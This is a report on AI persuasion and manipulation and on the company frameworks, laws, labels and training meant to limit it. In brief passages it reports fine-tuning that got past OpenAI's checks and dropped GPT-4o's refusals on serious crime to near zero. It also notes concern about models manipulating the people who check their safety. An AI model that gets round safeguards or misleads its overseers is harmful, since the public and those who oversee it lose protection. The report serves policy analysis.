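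Even the two careful models refused only 15 to 20 percent of requests to argue for conspiracy theories or for giving up control over AI. The experiment by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues showed that a model's arguments for conspiracy theories can persuade people. The models therefore refuse most reliably on subjects that would already horrify nearly every listener.

A determined user can also remove these safeguards. Kowal and colleagues trained GPT-4o further through OpenAI's customization service, using a method that got past the service's checks. Across five kinds of serious crime, the model's refusal rate fell from 9–39 percent to 0–2 percent.

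### What the companies promise

Leading AI companies publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they watch for and what they will do if a model acquires one. The three largest American developers treat manipulation differently:

| Company | Use of a model to manipulate people | Other measures |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Has a danger threshold, labelled exploratory | Policies and tests for extremist and other banned content |
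| OpenAI | Tracked until April 2025, now outside the framework | Rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning, investigations of misuse |
| Anthropic | No threshold | Usage policy and research on effects on society |

Google DeepMind (2025) announced its manipulation threshold in September 2025. Under Google's current *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, and severe, large-scale harm could reasonably follow. Google would then have to show that its safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level before releasing the model. Google recommends only moderately strong protection against theft of such a model, because it expects manipulation to do harm fairly slowly and society to be able to defend itself.

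The framework sets no numerical threshold for a substantial change, so it isn't clear whether the large but mostly short-lived shifts in the policy experiments would count. Google largely decides what does. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the latest version, criticizes the framework for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability. Google may also decide that releasing a dangerous model adds little risk if rival models are just as capable and have weaker safeguards. If every company reasoned this way, safeguards across the industry would fall to the level of the least careful company.

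Google tests its models on people. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes the nine studies by Akbulut and colleagues as the foundation for these tests. In those studies, success at manipulation in one area, such as finance, did not predict success in another, such as health, so a reassuring result about investments can't show that a model is safe in elections.

Small tests can also miss real changes. Google reported finding no evidence that Gemini 3 Pro was better at manipulation than its predecessor, although the new model attempted it more often. Kowal and colleagues point out that the average odds of changing someone's belief had roughly doubled, but the margins of error were too wide to show whether the increase was real. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) again assesses harmful manipulation, but its tests of safeguards against misuse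 cover cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction.

OpenAI made persuasion one of four tracked risks in its first framework, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models that act on their own. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said the company would handle persuasion outside the framework. OpenAI now tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

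The announcement doesn't specify which of these criteria persuasion fails, but several are hard for it to meet. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A stolen election would not obviously count. Propaganda is also much older than language models, and people who have been misled can change their minds, although voters who regret their choice usually have to wait years for another election.

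The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that a company can't protect itself by preparing only for dangers it can describe in detail. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be leaving persuasion to society and regulators, or to its own ordinary rules. Handling persuasion this way makes some sense given the small effects measured so far, but it is harder to defend as preparation for much stronger models, which is the framework's purpose.

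One of the replacements is the *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI calls it partly a target, not a claim that the models already behave that way. It also contains principles for OpenAI's own products, such as being open about the important rules behind a model's behaviour. OpenAI encourages outside developers to follow these principles but doesn't require it, although its usage policies still apply to them.

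Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research. It mentions manipulation mainly as something a model might do on its own initiative, for example to mislead the people who check its safety. Anthropic's reason is that the policy should stay focused on the most catastrophic risks. According to Anthropic (2026), the July 2026 version was still current in December.

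None of the three frameworks is meant to cover cases like a pensioner losing her savings or a dissident's friends turning against him. The companies handle those cases under their ordinary rules, which they enforce by closing accounts after they notice abuse.

### What the law forbids

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulation by AI since 2 February 2025. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban applies only if all of these conditions hold:

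1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. Their aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. People take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A separate ban covers systems that exploit someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation, again only if significant harm is likely.

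A chatbot that tricks people into a fake investment would meet all four conditions, but the hidden arguments in the basic income experiment by Velez and colleagues probably would not. A regulator could call the technique deceptive, but would also have to show that it had impaired people's judgement and was likely to do significant harm. That would be very difficult when the measured effect was so close to zero.

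The European Commission's guidelines on the ban also permit persuasion that is open about its aims and respects people's freedom to choose. A chatbot that openly argues for a carbon tax is therefore legal, however many people it persuades.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a wider duty to assess and reduce serious risks to society. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how they can do this. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must always assess, along with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Its section on manipulation focuses on influence over large populations or important decision-makers, so it does little to protect a private victim.

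Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code, so in Europe OpenAI and Anthropic have to assess a risk that their own frameworks leave out. Anthropic says in its policy that it will deal with such legal requirements in separate documents. Signing is voluntary, but the duties behind the code are legally binding, and the Commission has been able to fine companies for breaching them since 2 August 2026.

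On the same day, a rule took effect requiring companies to design chatbots so that people know they are talking to a machine, unless it is obvious. The Act also classes AI systems meant to influence votes as high-risk, which brings stricter checks, but EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to postpone those checks until December 2027.

American rules are narrower and come mainly from the states. Since 2019, California has forbidden people to use a bot that hides its artificial identity in order to deceive someone into a purchase or a vote. More recent laws deal with companion chatbots, which users treat as friends or partners:

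- New York's law has applied since November 2025. Operators must look for signs of suicidal thoughts and direct users to crisis services. They must also remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human.
- California's law has applied since January 2026. It has similar rules on suicide and adds protections for children, including regular reminders to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue.
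- Washington State's law takes effect in January 2027. It goes further by restricting manipulative techniques that keep minors emotionally attached to a chatbot.

The rules on suicide address a failing found in tests by Moore, Mock and colleagues, in which models often didn't discourage self-harm. The reminders will probably do less. Someone who believes a chatbot is a conscious machine with a message for them already knows that it isn't human. And a reminder every three hours doesn't affect someone who talks to it for two hours every night.

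### Labels, warnings and resistance training

Telling people that an AI wrote a message seems to have little effect on how persuasive it is. In a 2025 experiment, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies. They labeled some messages as written by an AI and others as written by a human expert, and left the rest unlabeled. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average, with no significant difference between the groups, although nearly 95 percent of the people who saw a label believed it.

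Labels can make people more sceptical of news without helping them tell true from false. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi tested headlines on 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Labelling a headline as AI-generated made people trust it less, whether it was true or false. The effect was only a third as large as that of labelling a headline false.

Platforms can have a larger effect by labelling particular claims. Across 21 experiments with 14,133 Americans, Cameron Martel and David Rand found that fact-checkers' warnings reduced belief in false headlines by about 28 percent and people's willingness to share them by about 25 percent. But fact-checkers have to see a claim before they can label it, which is possible for a public post that thousands of people read but seldom for claims a chatbot generates in a private conversation.

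Warnings about the persuader have had mixed results. They made no detectable difference in Costello and colleagues' study of conversations about conspiracy theories. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment with 2,144 Americans, accusing ChatGPT of political bias reduced its persuasive effect by 28 percent. If a warning worked equally well against the models that moved opinions by 12.9 points, those models would still move opinions by about 9.3 points.

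That warning also helped people keep false beliefs, because ChatGPT was correcting their misconceptions about economics. Making people suspicious of chatbots in general reduces good influence as well as bad.

Resistance training is meant to be more selective. Psychologists call it inoculation, because people see a weakened example of a manipulative tactic in advance, with an explanation of how it works. Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues made short videos about tactics such as scapegoating and false choices, and in 2022 they reported running them as YouTube ads. Viewers who answered a question within about a day were roughly 5 percent better at recognizing the tactics than people who hadn't seen the videos.

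The benefit tends to fade unless people get a reminder. Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed studies of games that teach the same lessons and found that players mostly became more likely to call any news false, without getting better at telling true news from false. The YouTube test instead measured whether people could name a tactic, so both results may be right.

Neither result shows that training would work against a chatbot. Shen and colleagues found that the amount of manipulation in a conversation hardly predicts how far people's beliefs will move, so someone who spots every trick may still be persuaded by the rest of the conversation. Checking facts is no easier than spotting tricks, since people barely notice when a persuader's claims are false.

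The most dependable protection may be to slow down the action a persuader wants. British banks can hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 hours while they investigate. The delay gives a victim time to talk to a relative, and it works even if nobody knows which model, if any, wrote the messages.

### The three hard cases

| Safeguard | True but one-sided argument | Openly available model | Persuasion the user invites |
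|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals by the model | Rare on ordinary politics | The operator can train them away | Common only on clearly harmful subjects |
| Company rules | Can stop banned campaigning | No company sees the conversation | Depend on training the model to disagree |
| EU ban | Probably doesn't apply | Applies if someone can find the operator | Applies only with a banned technique and likely harm |
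| Companion-chatbot laws | Don't apply | Cover public services, not private use | Cover suicide risk and, in some states, extra protection for minors |
| AI labels | Little effect | The operator can leave them out | The user already knows |
| Warnings and training | May help, but also weaken good arguments | Can work with any model | The user may not want to resist |

Most rules target lies or tricks, so they don't cover one-sided arguments. Suppose there are ten good reasons to build a dam and ten good reasons not to. A chatbot could give a voter only the reasons to build it, and every claim would pass a fact-check. The best remedy is for the voter to hear the other ten reasons, perhaps from another chatbot, but a voter who is convinced by the first ten has little reason to ask for them.

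Openly available models weaken nearly every safeguard that depends on a company. Begmuratov used FAR.AI's test on four such models and found that they argued for conspiracy theories 85 to 100 percent of the time. The best open models are less capable than the best closed ones, but the levers study showed that even a laptop-sized model can be persuasive. The law still applies to whoever runs such a model, but covert operators abroad are hard to identify and even harder to fine. Safeguards for the accounts and payments they use, and for the people they need to reach, are therefore more useful than another refusal built into the model.

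When a user invites persuasion, the chatbot must sometimes refuse or contradict them. Better training helps, as the tests by Moore, Mock and colleagues showed, but a user who dislikes being contradicted can move to a more agreeable chatbot. A blanket rule against invited persuasion would also prevent a chatbot from helping a smoker who asks to be talked into quitting.

### Would strict rules suppress legitimate advocacy?

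Campaigners, charities and doctors try to change people's minds every day, and a rule against AI persuasion could easily apply to them too. In January 2024, supporters of Dean Phillips, who was running for the Democratic presidential nomination, launched a chatbot that imitated him and told visitors it was an AI. OpenAI suspended the developer's account for breaking its rules against political campaigning and imitating people without consent. Those rules would also make it harder for a candidate with little money to answer thousands of voters' questions.

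Rules can drive out honest speech even when they don't ban it. Since October 2025, an EU law has required political advertisements to name their sponsors and has limited the use of personal data to target them. Google and Meta decided the law was too difficult to follow and stopped carrying political advertisements in the EU. Meta also stopped carrying advertisements about social issues there, which charities had used for their campaigns.

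Somebody also has to decide which views are too harmful to argue for. FAR.AI classes the statement "Vaccines should be a personal choice" as controversial. Many people believe this, and parliaments debate it. A model that refused to argue for it would look safer on a simple count of refusals, but it would be taking a side in a political argument. OpenAI has adopted intellectual freedom as a principle, meaning that AI should help people explore and debate ideas without arbitrary restrictions.

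The objection is strong against rules about which opinions a chatbot may defend, but much weaker against rules on fake identities, hidden sponsors and fraud, because an honest advocate doesn't need any of these. Such rules would have stopped the invented trauma counsellor on Reddit and allowed the Save the Children appeal. They would also allow a rich campaign to openly use the best model to give millions of voters one side of the story. Limits on campaign spending could restrain such a campaign without judging what it says, but many countries have weak limits or none, and American courts have struck down most caps on what candidates and outside groups may spend.
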